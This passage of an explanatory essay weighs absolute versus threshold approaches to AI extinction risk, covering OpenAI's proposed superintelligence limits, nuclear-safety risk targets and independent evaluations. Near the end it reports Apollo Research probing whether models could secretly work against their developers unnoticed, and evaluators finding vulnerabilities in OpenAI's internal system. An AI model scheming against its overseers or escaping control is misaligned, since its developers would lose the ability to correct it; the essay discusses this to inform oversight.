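Two months later OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They did not specify what chance of losing control they would accept, although their position sounds absolutist. They suggested measuring capability with perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity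 is hard to compare between companies and misses some improvements in reasoning. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

| Rule or proposal | Condition for going ahead |
|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence (Future of Life Institute) | Scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support |
| Draft treaty of November 2025 | Years of success in alignment, agreement on methods, controls on misuse, a monitored global project |
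| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Remaining risk is within "acceptable levels", with safety margins |
| OpenAI, guidelines on safety cases | A structured argument, a written dissent and no veto |
| OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 | Sufficient safeguards, starting with reliable monitoring |

None of these conditions is a probability of extinction. People can test for capability levels, and a model that plainly lacks a dangerous ability needs no precise risk estimate. OpenAI also treats a model as having reached a level if the company cannot rule that out, which puts the burden of proof on the company. But once a model has a dangerous ability, someone has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough, and that means judging how much risk to accept, even without a stated number.

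### Numbers from nuclear safety

Critics of AI companies often ask them to be as careful as the nuclear industry. Robinson wants them to use redundant safeguards, as nuclear plants and airports do, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. The researchers behind the draft treaty call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and point out that nuclear regulators require strict precautions against dangers that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. Neither Robinson nor the researchers say what probability would be low enough.

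One target American regulators use for nuclear reactors is a chance of about 1 in 100,000 per year of a large, early release of radioactivity. Applying it to extinction would be far too lenient, since it would allow 80,000 expected deaths a year. A fairer comparison matches expected deaths. If a large release killed 10,000 people, the target would allow 0.1 expected deaths per reactor per year, which for extinction means a yearly probability of 1 in 80 billion.

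No AI developer could show that a powerful system met such a limit. Nuclear engineers estimate accident risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, and they have decades of operating records. Nobody has comparable records for the steps by which an AI system might escape control. AI developers and governments could therefore copy the nuclear industry's methods, such as redundant safeguards and independent licensing, more easily than its numerical risk limits.

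In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommend that companies set a numerical limit on risk, use it to help choose their capability levels, and then base most decisions on those levels rather than directly on the limit. This would not make risk estimates more reliable, but companies would have to say what their capability levels are meant to achieve, and others could then object that the limit was too high.

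### Measures that both views support

At the probabilities of extinction that several AI leaders give, absolutists and most people with a threshold agree on much. Someone who would accept at most a 1% chance of extinction has as much reason as an absolutist to stop a project with a 10% chance. They would disagree about the project only if its risk fell below 1%.

Absolutists and people who accept risk below a threshold both have reason to want governments to be able to halt AI development quickly. An absolutist would use that power at once, while someone with a threshold needs it in case the risk turns out to be too high. The researchers who drafted the treaty propose starting with transparency and confidence-building between countries, which requires much less political will than a halt. Locating the world's AI chips would be a useful early step, since it gets harder as more chips enter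 use.

Both views also support independent checks. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that four outside organisations agreed in November 2026 to assess OpenAI's systems. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months to investigate whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. The arrangement also doesn't let evaluators stop a training run.

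OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October 2026, after cutting off their internet access. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that three weeks later the evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal system. Absolutists and people who accept risks below some threshold would both want OpenAI to fix them. Absolutists would also say that OpenAI should not have resumed training if doing so carried any chance of extinction. On the threshold view, whether it should have resumed depends on how large the remaining risk was, which nobody has measured.
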